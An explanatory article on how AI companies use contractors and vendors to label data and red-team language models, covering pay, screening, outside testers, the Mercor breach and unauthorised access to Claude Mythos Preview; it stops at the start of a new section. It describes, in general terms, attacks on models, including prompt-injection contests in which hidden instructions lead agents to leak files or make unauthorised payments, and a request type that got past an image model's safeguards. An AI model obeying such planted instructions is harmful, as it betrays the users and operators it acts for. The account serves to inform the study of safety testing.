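# Human-data teams in AI development: how contractors test models and what happens to their findings

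## What human-data teams are and how they came to test models

A human-data team is the group inside an AI company that designs, buys and checks the data people produce for training and evaluating the company's models. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns from a huge amount of existing text, which makes its output fluent but not reliably useful, and sometimes dangerous. To fix this, companies pay people to write and rate answers, and to spend hours trying to make a model misbehave. Many of these people are contractors rather than employees of the AI company, and they usually come through a vendor, a firm that recruits, pays and manages them.

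### What the teams do

The best public descriptions of this work are job adverts, and the most detailed are from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns*, the manager first agrees with researchers what data they need, what would count as success and how to measure quality. The manager then runs a campaign, which is one bounded round of data collection with its own goal, instructions, workers and checks. The manager does this with outside vendors and "AI trainers", OpenAI's name for the people who produce the data, and builds dashboards to track progress. A less senior OpenAI post, *Program Manager, Human Data*, covers the daily work of writing the instructions, calibrating the trainers so that they apply the same standard, reviewing their work and explaining what was wrong with it. OpenAI's *Human - AI Interaction Specialist* (2024) adds hiring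 tests for labellers, experiments on what improves their work, and "golden datasets", which are collections of items whose correct answers the team already trusts.

The team also serves OpenAI's safety staff, chiefly the Preparedness team, which assesses the most severe risks from new models, and the Safety Systems team. In a now-closed advert for a *Safety Program Manager, Human Data*, OpenAI told applicants that the outcome of their work "will inform deployment decisions". Its *Research Program Manager* advert for adversarial model research describes a more direct role, in which the new hire is to run campaigns of deliberate attacks on models and get the findings into training and deployment. These adverts show what OpenAI wants from new employees, but they are weak evidence that a finding ever changed a launch.

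Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the same name for its team. According to Anthropic's *Program Operations Manager, Human Data*, the team works with outside experts, including clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers and philosophers. The manager onboards them, grants and audits their access to internal systems, and reconciles the company's records with the vendor's. Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager* lists safety, tool use and other skills as areas for data collection. A separate platform team at Anthropic builds the screens on which vendors' workers do their tasks.

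xAI, the maker of Grok, draws the boundary elsewhere. Its recent adverts carry the name SpaceXSI, and in xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026) the manager links the engineers with "tutors", who produce the data. At least some of those who label data belong to the Human Data Team itself, as xAI's *Business Expert* makes plain, so they are not a vendor's workforce at arm's length. xAI has also recruited tutors to label risk scenarios and questions of policy compliance. At Meta, the job in Meta's *Research Data Program Manager* (2026) runs from writing instructions to monitoring quality, with safety as one item in a list of data types. Neither that advert nor xAI's for a manager mentions attacks on models. Both companies may well run them through these teams, but the adverts don't settle it.

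Google DeepMind appears to publish no current description of its human-data work. The closest is a 2024 job posting, *Data Operations Associate, Mountain View (12-month FTC)*, which survives as a copy on a third-party job site. The duties are familiar: the associate runs "human data collection campaigns" and deals with vendors and raters. The associate also reports weekly on workloads and spending.

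### Labelling, red teaming and what the data trains

In data labelling, people rate, rank, classify or write examples that a company uses to train or evaluate a model. A common form for chatbots is the comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. With many thousands of these choices, a company can train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people would choose and to score new answers.

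Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score to train the chatbot. The chatbot produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read each answer, so the labellers' judgements, including their mistakes, now affect the scoring of millions of answers they never saw.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or unwanted behaviour, so that the company can record the failure and fix it. Each attempt is called an attack, whether it takes one message or several. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) trace the term to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. The colour red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy in the Cold War. Computer security firms later borrowed the term for people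 who break into a system on its owner's behalf.

Developers can also use recorded failures to build a safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful messages. The classifier can read what the user writes, what the chatbot writes, or both. It can disrupt harmless conversations by flagging too much or let harmful messages through by flagging too little.

### From labels to attacks, 2019 to 2022

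The early work at OpenAI involved labelling text, not attacking models. In 2019 its researchers wanted to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write text with qualities that nobody has a formula for, such as a cheerful continuation of a story or a good summary. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), they sent the vendor Scale AI sets of four texts, and a labeller picked the best in each set. They also gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's about 86% of the time.

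Training the model to summarise took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries even to ones written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were treating copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. Labellers also often disagreed with the researchers, and OpenAI could only partly check the standards of the people whose judgement it was training on. Two researchers picked the same text out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but a researcher and a Scale labeller agreed only 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on one kind of summary.

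The same year, Facebook researchers introduced attacks on a classifier that detects offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers (contractors who take short paid tasks from an open online platform) to write messages that they themselves found offensive but that the classifier would label safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through and had crowdworkers attack the new version, for three rounds of 1,000 messages. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% in every round of attacks, so the attacks produced different data from a plain request for offensive text.

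Training on attacks improved the classifier's score on new attacks but lowered it on an older test of Wikipedia comments. Dinan and colleagues scored their classifiers by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. On attacks held back from training, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6, while one trained on the ordinary messages scored 41.8. On the Wikipedia comments, the attack-trained classifier scored 78.0, compared with 83.3 for the original.

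In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), also at Facebook, had crowdworkers test the chatbot itself. Each worker held a 14-turn conversation, tried to provoke the bot into an unsafe reply, and marked every reply safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, the worker also estimated what share of the population would consider it unsafe. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots, or roughly 10,000 labeled failures. The researchers used them to train a better safety classifier, which could replace a bad reply with a stock sentence or a change of subject.

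The tick-box explains much of why one workforce came to do both jobs. A person who has just made a model fail has already read the reply and knows what they were trying to make it do, so they can label it immediately. Anyone else would have to read the conversation first, and the company would have to pay for that time. A company that already buys labels also has contracts, instructions and payment systems in place, so it only needs to change the task.

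*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. At each turn, the attacker saw two replies and was asked to choose the more harmful one. This gave the attacker two chances per message to catch a failure and gave the researchers a comparison they could use to train a preference model. Anthropic then used the preference model to train the chatbot itself, whereas Facebook had used its workers' labels for a filter around the chatbot.

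Having the same people attack a model and label the results has drawbacks. Attackers who label are judging their own work, and Gillespie and colleagues note that the Anthropic project used the same untrained crowdworkers for both jobs. Xu and colleagues had three other people verify each label, for this reason or a similar one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes a less obvious problem. Workers asking for help chose the more helpful reply, while attackers chose the more harmful one, so the attackers' conversations grew steadily more harmful. This can help attackers find failures quickly, but the researchers came to believe that it had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have people choose mainly the better reply.

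In these studies, researchers designed the data collection themselves, including the wording of the task. By 2024, companies were hiring other people to design it, and the role was still new enough for OpenAI to describe its interaction-specialist post as the "first of its kind".

### Who asks, who collects and who else tests

A campaign usually starts with somebody outside the human-data team. Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager, Knowledge* describes a manager who collects data for teams including Safeguards, which works against misuse of Claude, and the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Join our team* lists openings in those groups separately from those in Human Data. Roughly, the safety researchers decide what they need to know and what the results mean, and the human-data team is responsible for ensuring that the data suits that purpose. The division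 is less clear at OpenAI, where the adversarial research post is within Human Data but OpenAI expects the person in it to turn vague signs of risk into a research plan.

Automated red teaming, in which a model or program writes the attacks, is a separate job, done mostly by researchers and engineers. It can still depend on contractors' work. Ganguli and colleagues note that one early automated system started from the conversations that Xu's crowdworkers had produced.

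In principle, outside evaluators test a model without belonging to the company's data operation. Gillespie and colleagues mention the more than 50 experts whom OpenAI consulted before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, specialist security firms, and the about 2,000 volunteers who attacked several companies' models at the hacking conference DEF CON that summer. An independent evaluator chooses what to look for, whereas a contractor follows the company's instructions. An expert whom the company invites and rewards with free access to its models falls somewhere between the two.

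### One invented finding, from request to release

This example and its numbers are made up. Safety researchers are preparing a new chatbot. Several parents complained that the last version gave their children diet plans no doctor would approve. The researchers want to know how often this happens and want examples to train on, so they ask the human-data team for 2,000 conversations in English and Spanish.

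A program manager writes the instructions. They count a plan as a failure if it would harm a person who shows signs of an eating disorder, but they don't count ordinary advice on losing weight. The vendor finds sixty people, including a few nurses and dietitians, and each takes a short test on conversations the team has already judged. Eleven fail, and the vendor replaces them.

One of those who pass is a former school nurse. On her third day she poses as a teenager, and in response to her sixth message the chatbot gives her a week-long meal plan with far too little food to live on. The screen shows two replies. She picks the worse one, marks it severe and adds a note that the user had given her age as fifteen.

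Two other contractors read the conversation without seeing her rating. One agrees with her. The other marks it safe because the chatbot also told the user to see a doctor. A dietitian on the project decides it is a failure, and the manager adds a line to the instructions saying that a warning does not excuse the plan. By then reviewers have judged 300 conversations without that line, and the manager has to send them all back.

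The conversation then goes through a quality check. Software looks for text copied from other conversations, and the manager reviews the nurse's results on test items with known answers. Her work passes. Another worker has submitted one conversation 140 times with the names changed. If the manager had missed this, one failure would have been counted 140 times.

The researchers now add the nurse's two replies to the preference model's data and mark the one she did not pick as the better reply. They give the bad reply to the safety classifier as an example to flag. They also add several hundred harmless questions about food, because otherwise the new chatbot might refuse anyone who mentions a diet, a fault known as over-refusal. They keep a fifth of the conversations out of training to use as a test.

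The old version fails that test 11% of the time and the new one 3%. The head of safety takes the figures to the executives who decide on the launch. They could delay it or accept the 3%, and they choose to launch with the classifier on a stricter setting for users who seem to be minors. The nurse's contract ended five weeks earlier, and nobody tells her the results. Nobody could say how much of the drop came from her conversation, or even from the campaign, because the researchers had changed a dozen other things about the model in the same month.

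## Who is recruited to test models, and through whom

An AI company can pay people on an online platform to attack its model, keep a trained group of contractors for months, or hire specialists by the hour. It can also invite outsiders to test the model before launch, or offer prizes for successful attacks. The choice affects what the company finds, because people mostly notice the failures they know how to recognise.

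### Crowdworkers

The crowd behind the 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's 2022 project is unusually well documented. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 attackers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and the other 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. All lived in the United States. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, which put them at or above California's minimum wage of $15. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. At the Mechanical Turk rates, each attack cost Anthropic $1.50 to $1.90, so the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, before fees and the researchers' time.

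For that money a company gets many attempts. The researchers gave workers a short list of example topics, asked them to be creative, and encouraged them to choose subjects within their own tolerance for risk. This approach works well for finding failures that any adult can recognise, such as insults or advice on how to cheat somebody. It works less well for failures that take training to spot, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know what their workers were expert in. They compared their results with an earlier test of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI had picked specialists. Some of the harms were the same, but the specialists had also covered copyright and trademarks, which are missing from Anthropic's data. Letting people avoid subjects that upset them is kind, but it probably means that hardly anybody tests some subjects.

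The headcount also overstates the variety. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, compared with about 30 each for everyone else. Only 115 people answered a survey about their background. None of them was under 25, and one described themselves as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, so this group was unlikely to catch failures in teenagers' slang or in conversations with Spanish-speaking families. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether different kinds of people had found different failures.

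### Long-term contractors and how companies screen them

OpenAI chose a smaller and more closely managed group for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote and ranked answers rather than attacking the model, but their selection is still useful to study because companies seldom publish a screening test in this much detail.

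The researchers wanted people who would notice when a text was likely to hurt or offend. They put together a set of prompts and answers, some of them sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings, whether through sexual, violent, political or judgemental content. They labelled the set themselves and measured how often each candidate's labels agreed with theirs. The candidates then ranked several answers to the same customer prompt, and the researchers compared those rankings with their own.

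Candidates then took a writing test, in which they answered a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7. Lastly, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team whose members could together recognise insults against many different groups, but it could not lawfully hire contractors by demographic.

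The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average mark of 6 for the written answers. Because they could not score candidates' opinions of their own abilities, they made the final selection by judgement, using anonymised results. The people they chose received training on the project, written instructions for each task and access to a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions.

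Two of these four tests measure agreement with the researchers, which makes sense if the researchers are good judges of what is harmful. If they aren't, a candidate who spotted an insult they had missed would have lost marks for it, and the company would have turned away the kind of person it wanted.

It is also unclear how much the screening improved labellers' judgement. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, and kept their work out of the training data. These unscreened labellers agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened ones, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But the screening tested how labellers handled sensitive material, and only about 7% of the prompts used to train the preference model contained any, so even a large advantage on those prompts would barely have changed the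 overall figures.

Keeping the same people lets them learn a complicated rule, ask about a hard case and apply the answer the next day. This makes them suited to testing for failures that depend on fine distinctions in a company's policy, which a crowdworker on a ten-minute task has no time to learn. The weakness is that a few dozen people have to represent everyone. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. A stable group may also get used to the model and stop trying things that a newcomer would try.

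### The vendors

Scale AI, which had supplied labellers for OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments in 2019, was for years the best-known vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. News reports that month said that Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers and Meta rivals, were winding down their work with Scale. They had reason to be cautious, because a vendor holds its customers' instructions and examples, which show fairly well what a customer's next model still does badly.

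The competitors started out with different groups of people. Surge AI has always specialised in data labelling. Turing used to place remote software engineers, Handshake ran a job site for students, and Prolific found participants for academic studies.

Mercor, a San Francisco start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits professionals, including astronomers, psychologists, lawyers, investment bankers and comedians. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays contractors $250 for referring someone, which has filled LinkedIn with its adverts.

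Mercor's screening is very different from OpenAI's 2022 test and starts with a video interview conducted by an AI. Mercor says it also asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screen and show their work. Successful applicants must install software that tracks their time, partly because some contractors have used AI to do the critiquing for them.

OpenAI's researchers marked samples of the work that candidates would do, which is slow and would be hard to repeat for tens of thousands of people. AI interviews can easily handle that many, but unless applicants also have to do some of the work, the interviews mostly test how well they talk about their field. This limitation could matter a good deal for red teaming, since a person can know a lot about medicine and have no talent for making a chatbot misbehave.

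Applicants don't always know what they are being screened for. Katie Williams, a video editor in Houston, answered what looked like an advert for a video editor. An AI interviewed her, and she wasn't quite sure what the job involved. It turned out to be writing captions for video clips and rating videos that a model had made. Laura Kittel, an academic, objected to a contract that she read as giving a client free use of her past and future papers. When she asked for changes, an AI assistant called Melvin replied that the contract could not be amended. Mercor says the terms cover only material that a contractor chooses to use on a project. A company that recruits this way may lose some of the careful people it wants.

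A developer that uses several vendors may still get some of the same people from each. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains AI for Mercor in her slow months, has also worked for two other companies in the same business. If many contractors do the same, two developers with different vendors could share some testers, along with those testers' blind spots.

### Experts and what they cost

Specialists can recognize wrong or dangerously accurate answers that a layperson would miss. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of scientists who assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models dealt with laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues expect such specialists to become harder to find, because as models reason better in difficult subjects, a person needs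 to know more to judge how risky an answer is.

Experts find few problems outside their field, and they struggle to judge whether an answer would help someone who knows nothing about it. A chemist reading instructions may fill in a missing step without noticing that it is missing.

Pay for this work varies widely. Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science, was studying the ethics of data work when he signed up to write difficult reasoning questions for OpenAI. He was surprised to earn $100 an hour, because he had read reports of contractors elsewhere earning $1 to $2. In *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he describes a division between graphic, disturbing labelling that pays very little and abstract work that pays well because only experts can do it.

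| Date | Work | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Attacking Anthropic's models, through Mechanical Turk | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations | Ganguli and colleagues |
| 2022 | The same, through Upwork | $20 an hour | Ganguli and colleagues |
| By July 2024 | Labelling by some contractors around the world | $1 to $2 an hour, from reports Robertson had read | Stanford HAI |
| By July 2024 | Writing hard questions for OpenAI | $100 an hour | Stanford HAI |
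| 2025 | Captioning and rating video for Mercor | Up to $45 an hour | Mint |
| 2025 | Improving a model's grasp of poetry for Mercor | Up to $150 an hour | Mint |
| 2025 | Helping to develop a medical decision tool for Mercor, as a dermatologist | Up to $250 an hour | Mint |

Only the two rates from 2022 are for attacking a model. The others are for labelling, writing or advising, so they are at best a rough guide to what an expert red teamer costs now. The lowest figure is second-hand, and the $100 figure reflects one person's experience.

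Mercor's advertised rates are upper limits, and its total spending suggests that they are far from typical. The company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, which is three hours' work at $45 an hour or about half an hour at the dermatologist's rate. Either most contractors work short days or few earn close to the top rates, and quite possibly both are true.

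### Invited outside red teamers

The outsiders a company invites to test a model before release are often experts too. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major launches since DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these testers include individual specialists, academic groups and firms that sell red teaming as a service.

OpenAI's staff make the initial choice of what to test, based on early results, past trouble with the company's content rules and how people are likely to use the product. For each area, they try to write down who might be harmed, by whom and how. They then look for suitable testers, considering profession, education, age, gender, location and language. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power or act on its own. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, staff were more concerned with misleading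 pictures and bias. The outside testers can narrow these areas or add to them once they start work.

This method is best suited to products so new that nobody has written a reliable test for them. Outside testers of GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A fixed list of questions probably wouldn't have caught that. Red teamers on an early DALL-E system found a type of request that got past its safeguards against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Because the GPT-4o testers were a varied group, their recordings covered a range of voices and accents, which OpenAI used to build tests of how well the model served different speakers.

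Ahmad and colleagues also value outsiders for their independence, which can reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That independence is somewhat limited, because OpenAI selects the testers and sets the initial questions. Some testers also have research or business interests that benefit from seeing a model early. Ahmad and colleagues treat this as a matter of fairness to competitors, but it could also make testers reluctant to annoy the company that gave them access.

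External red teaming takes so much staff time and money that Ahmad and colleagues doubt organisations with fewer resources could do it at scale. The results also become outdated quickly, because a company may change the model after testing. OpenAI relies on internal red teams when intellectual property or legal restrictions prevent external testing. These teams also make the early observations that help it plan external campaigns.

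### Competitions and bug bounties

A competition opens the work to people recruiters would not have thought of, such as the volunteers at DEF CON. A bug bounty is similar but ongoing, and the company pays anyone who reports a flaw that meets its conditions. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic lists a live bug bounty among its tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

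In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, the outside tests for prompt injection come from Gray Swan, a firm that runs public contests in attacking models. The tests check whether hidden instructions can lead an agent to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. Prizes suit this kind of failure because the organisers can clearly define a win, such as getting the agent to send a private file to the attacker.

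Contests are much less useful for finding harm that builds up slowly and has no clear endpoint, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's eating disorder over several weeks. The payment rules also steer contestants towards whatever earns a prize. The low cost is attractive, though, because a company that pays only for successful attempts gets the failed ones free.

Gray Swan can also reuse successful attacks. It tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in 2026, months before the model's release in September. The contestants had presumably targeted older models, so the result mainly shows how well Astra resists attacks that had worked on other models. A determined person who spends a week attacking Astra itself may do better.

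### What companies disclose about their testers

OpenAI reported that 65 red teamers took part in the last stage of testing GPT-4o in 2024, using the voice mode of its iPhone app to test the final candidates for release. That is a fifth the size of Anthropic's 2022 crowd, but the two numbers aren't really comparable. OpenAI's figure covers a selected group in the last stage of testing, while Anthropic's includes everyone who completed a task, even people who made only a handful of attempts.

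OpenAI is less specific in the safety overview of the Astra card. It attributes part of its confidence in the model to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but doesn't say how many people took part, what they knew or how long they spent. Ahmad and colleagues don't give headcounts or pay in their account of OpenAI's methods either.

People are also less visible in the Astra results because models now write many of the attacks. OpenAI used attacker models to generate its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. For longer conversations, it used automated attackers developed from internal red-teaming exercises. Human red teamers supplied some of the difficult requests in a separate set of safety tests, but the results do not show how much human effort went into attacking Astra.

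Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections on crowdworkers and external testing, each less than a page long. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from a year earlier, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards against misuse for hacking, and concluded that this was extremely difficult but not impossible. That result would be reassuring if the testers were a team of professional hackers with a month to work, but not if they were a few generalists with an afternoon.

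The same gap exists for the people who label data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, partly to find out how each company had hired, selected and prepared its labellers. The companies mostly explained the form of the task, such as choosing between two answers, and gave much less information about how they had selected and trained labellers or how the labellers' backgrounds might have affected the data.

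## What contractors are allowed to see, and what has leaked

Companies also limit what they tell testers, because realistic tests often require sharing secrets. Testers need the unreleased model to find failures before launch, and they need the rules it should follow to tell failures from acceptable behaviour. For some tests, the company also has to switch off some of the model's safeguards, because testers can't see how the model would answer a harmful request if a safety classifier blocks it.

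A competitor could learn a good deal from an unreleased model and the rules that go with it. An attacker could use the same rules to find the boundary between requests the model should accept and requests it should refuse. A model with weakened safeguards is probably the most sensitive, because anyone who obtains it can skip defeating them. Outside firms sometimes test such models. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests took place at a partner firm, Irregular, without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's generally available models.

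A company can avoid much of this risk by testing in-house, as OpenAI does when legal restrictions rule out external testers, but it then loses the people most likely to notice what its own staff have missed.

### The usual protections and what they cost

A vendor can hide the client's name from contractors. Mercor has kept its experts from knowing whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This hardly matters to a lawyer correcting a model's summary of a contract, but it matters more in red teaming, because companies have different rules and a reply that counts as a failure at one may be fine at another. A contractor who doesn't know the client can't read its published policies or look up users' complaints. The vendor can copy the relevant rules into the instructions, but those may well reveal who the client is.

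Keeping models anonymous does help when people compare answers from two of them, since they might otherwise favour the company they like.

Confidentiality agreements let a company take action against a contractor who leaks, though they can't physically prevent a leak. They also limit what testers can publish and whom they can talk to about distressing material. They make the testing itself harder because a contractor who is unsure about a case can't show it to a knowledgeable friend, so someone inside the project has to answer instead. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers could ask the researchers directly in a shared chat room, which is difficult to arrange if contractors aren't supposed to know who the researchers are.

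Companies also choose where the work takes place. Contractors may reach the model through accounts and systems that the vendor manages, in which case the model is only as safe as the vendor's security. Or they may log in to the AI company's own platform, where the company can watch what they do and close an account itself. Mercor (2026) says many of its customers work this way. Even then, some of the material may end up outside the platform. TechInformed reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools a project may use, and a Slack discussion of a hard case can reveal a rule as clearly as the written instructions do.

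Limiting access by task gives contractors only the model version, features and instructions they need, so one careless or dishonest person can leak only a small part of a project. But it also makes unexpected failures harder to find. The outsiders who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice had access to the voice feature, and a contractor with only a text box and a list of diet questions could not have found that problem.

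Hiding a test's purpose from contractors probably harms the test more than any other restriction. Suppose a vendor asks contractors to write questions about household chemicals. Researchers looking for dangerous answers want the questions a poisoner would ask, while researchers studying over-refusal want the questions of someone cleaning a bathroom. Contractors who don't know which group they are working for will write a mixture that suits neither. If the school nurse in the earlier invented example had only been told to pose as a teenager and chat about food, she might have stopped after three pleasant messages, well before the chatbot produced its meal plan.

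Contractors may not know what kind of material a task contains. Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation that supports people on Mechanical Turk, told a student group described by Stanford HAI about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, with no guidance. The students recommended telling people at the start what an assignment involves and letting them move to a less toxic one. A company could do both without naming itself or its model, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse not to.

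### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to collect passwords and access keys from any system that installed it. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted at the time that Mercor was the first victim to publicly acknowledge being breached in the campaign.

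The published dates for the breach conflict. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March as the day the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts, reports an intruder in the company's systems from 24 to 30 March. Mercor's dates are probably more reliable because they come from a completed investigation.

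The amount of data the hackers took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's breakdown, which draws on the hackers' claims and court filings, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The gang had data to sell and so had reason to exaggerate, but it did publish samples, including what looked like Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

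In its own account, published on 25 June, Mercor said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information, that it had no evidence of fraud and that the breach had not touched employee data. Mercor gave no figure in this public update. The first lawsuit put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, which is compatible with Mercor's description because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. Almost three months after the intrusion, Mercor offered the affected experts two years of free credit monitoring.

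AI companies had a different worry, that the hackers might have obtained details of how Mercor's clients select data, instruct labellers and train their models. The Next Web reported this possibility, citing Wired. It would be a serious leak of contractor guidelines, but Nolan described the reports of exposed client projects as unconfirmed. Mercor later called the impact on customer information "very limited" because so many customers use their own platforms, and Mercor gave each customer its findings privately. Even a very limited leak could include something important, since the complete instructions for a campaign might take up only a few pages.

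Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a Meta spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Journal's article as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its June update, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Mercor didn't name the labs, so it's unclear whether Meta had resumed work. If the claim is true, either the labs found little damage or they needed Mercor's experts too much to leave.

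Contractors began suing on 1 April, and HR Dive found at least four class actions in the federal court for Northern California that month. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which relies on the Journal's reporting. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Some complaints also accuse Mercor of giving clients data from its monitoring of contractors' computers, training AI on recorded interviews, and training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor says it strongly disputes these "speculative claims".

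The alleged screenshots matter to clients as well as contractors. If a vendor's monitoring software captures a contractor's screen during a task, the vendor gets a copy of whatever is on it, possibly including the client's instructions and an unreleased model's replies. Even a client that kept everything on its own platform would then depend on the vendor's security.

Mercor says that since the breach it has audited the outside software it uses, tightened its cloud and network controls, and begun regularly replacing its passwords and access keys. It also has independent researchers trying to break in and a service watching for intrusions around the clock. These are sensible defences against a stranger with a stolen password, but they would do much less to stop a contractor from sharing a legitimate account.

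### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, a week after the intrusion at Mercor ended, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only selected organisations access, for defensive work. A small group gained unauthorised access to it the same day, according to a Bloomberg report of 21 April that other outlets summarised. The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models.

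One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), retelling Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that the group combined this person's access with a guess, based partly on information from the Mercor breach, about where Anthropic kept the model. If that is right, even a "very limited" loss of customer information helped strangers find one of the most restricted models in the industry.

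The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. Its aims seem to have been fairly innocent. Members used Mythos for jobs such as building simple websites, not for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which is more worrying, but less evidence supports it.

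Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendors' environments. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company also said it had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. Anthropic appears not to have published the outcome of the investigation, so it is unclear whether or when the group lost access, and whether anyone else got in the same way. The reports don't describe the job of the contractor, who may have had nothing to do with testing or labelling. The case is therefore evidence about the security of vendor environments, not about the honesty of red teamers.

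David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies, and that companies needed to further limit access to their most vital systems. Using fewer testers might weaken testing less than expected. A small minority of the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project produced most of the attacks, so the researchers could have excluded the rest and kept most of the data. But they could not have known beforehand whom to keep, and they would have lost any attacks that only the others would have tried.

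### Harm to people outside the test

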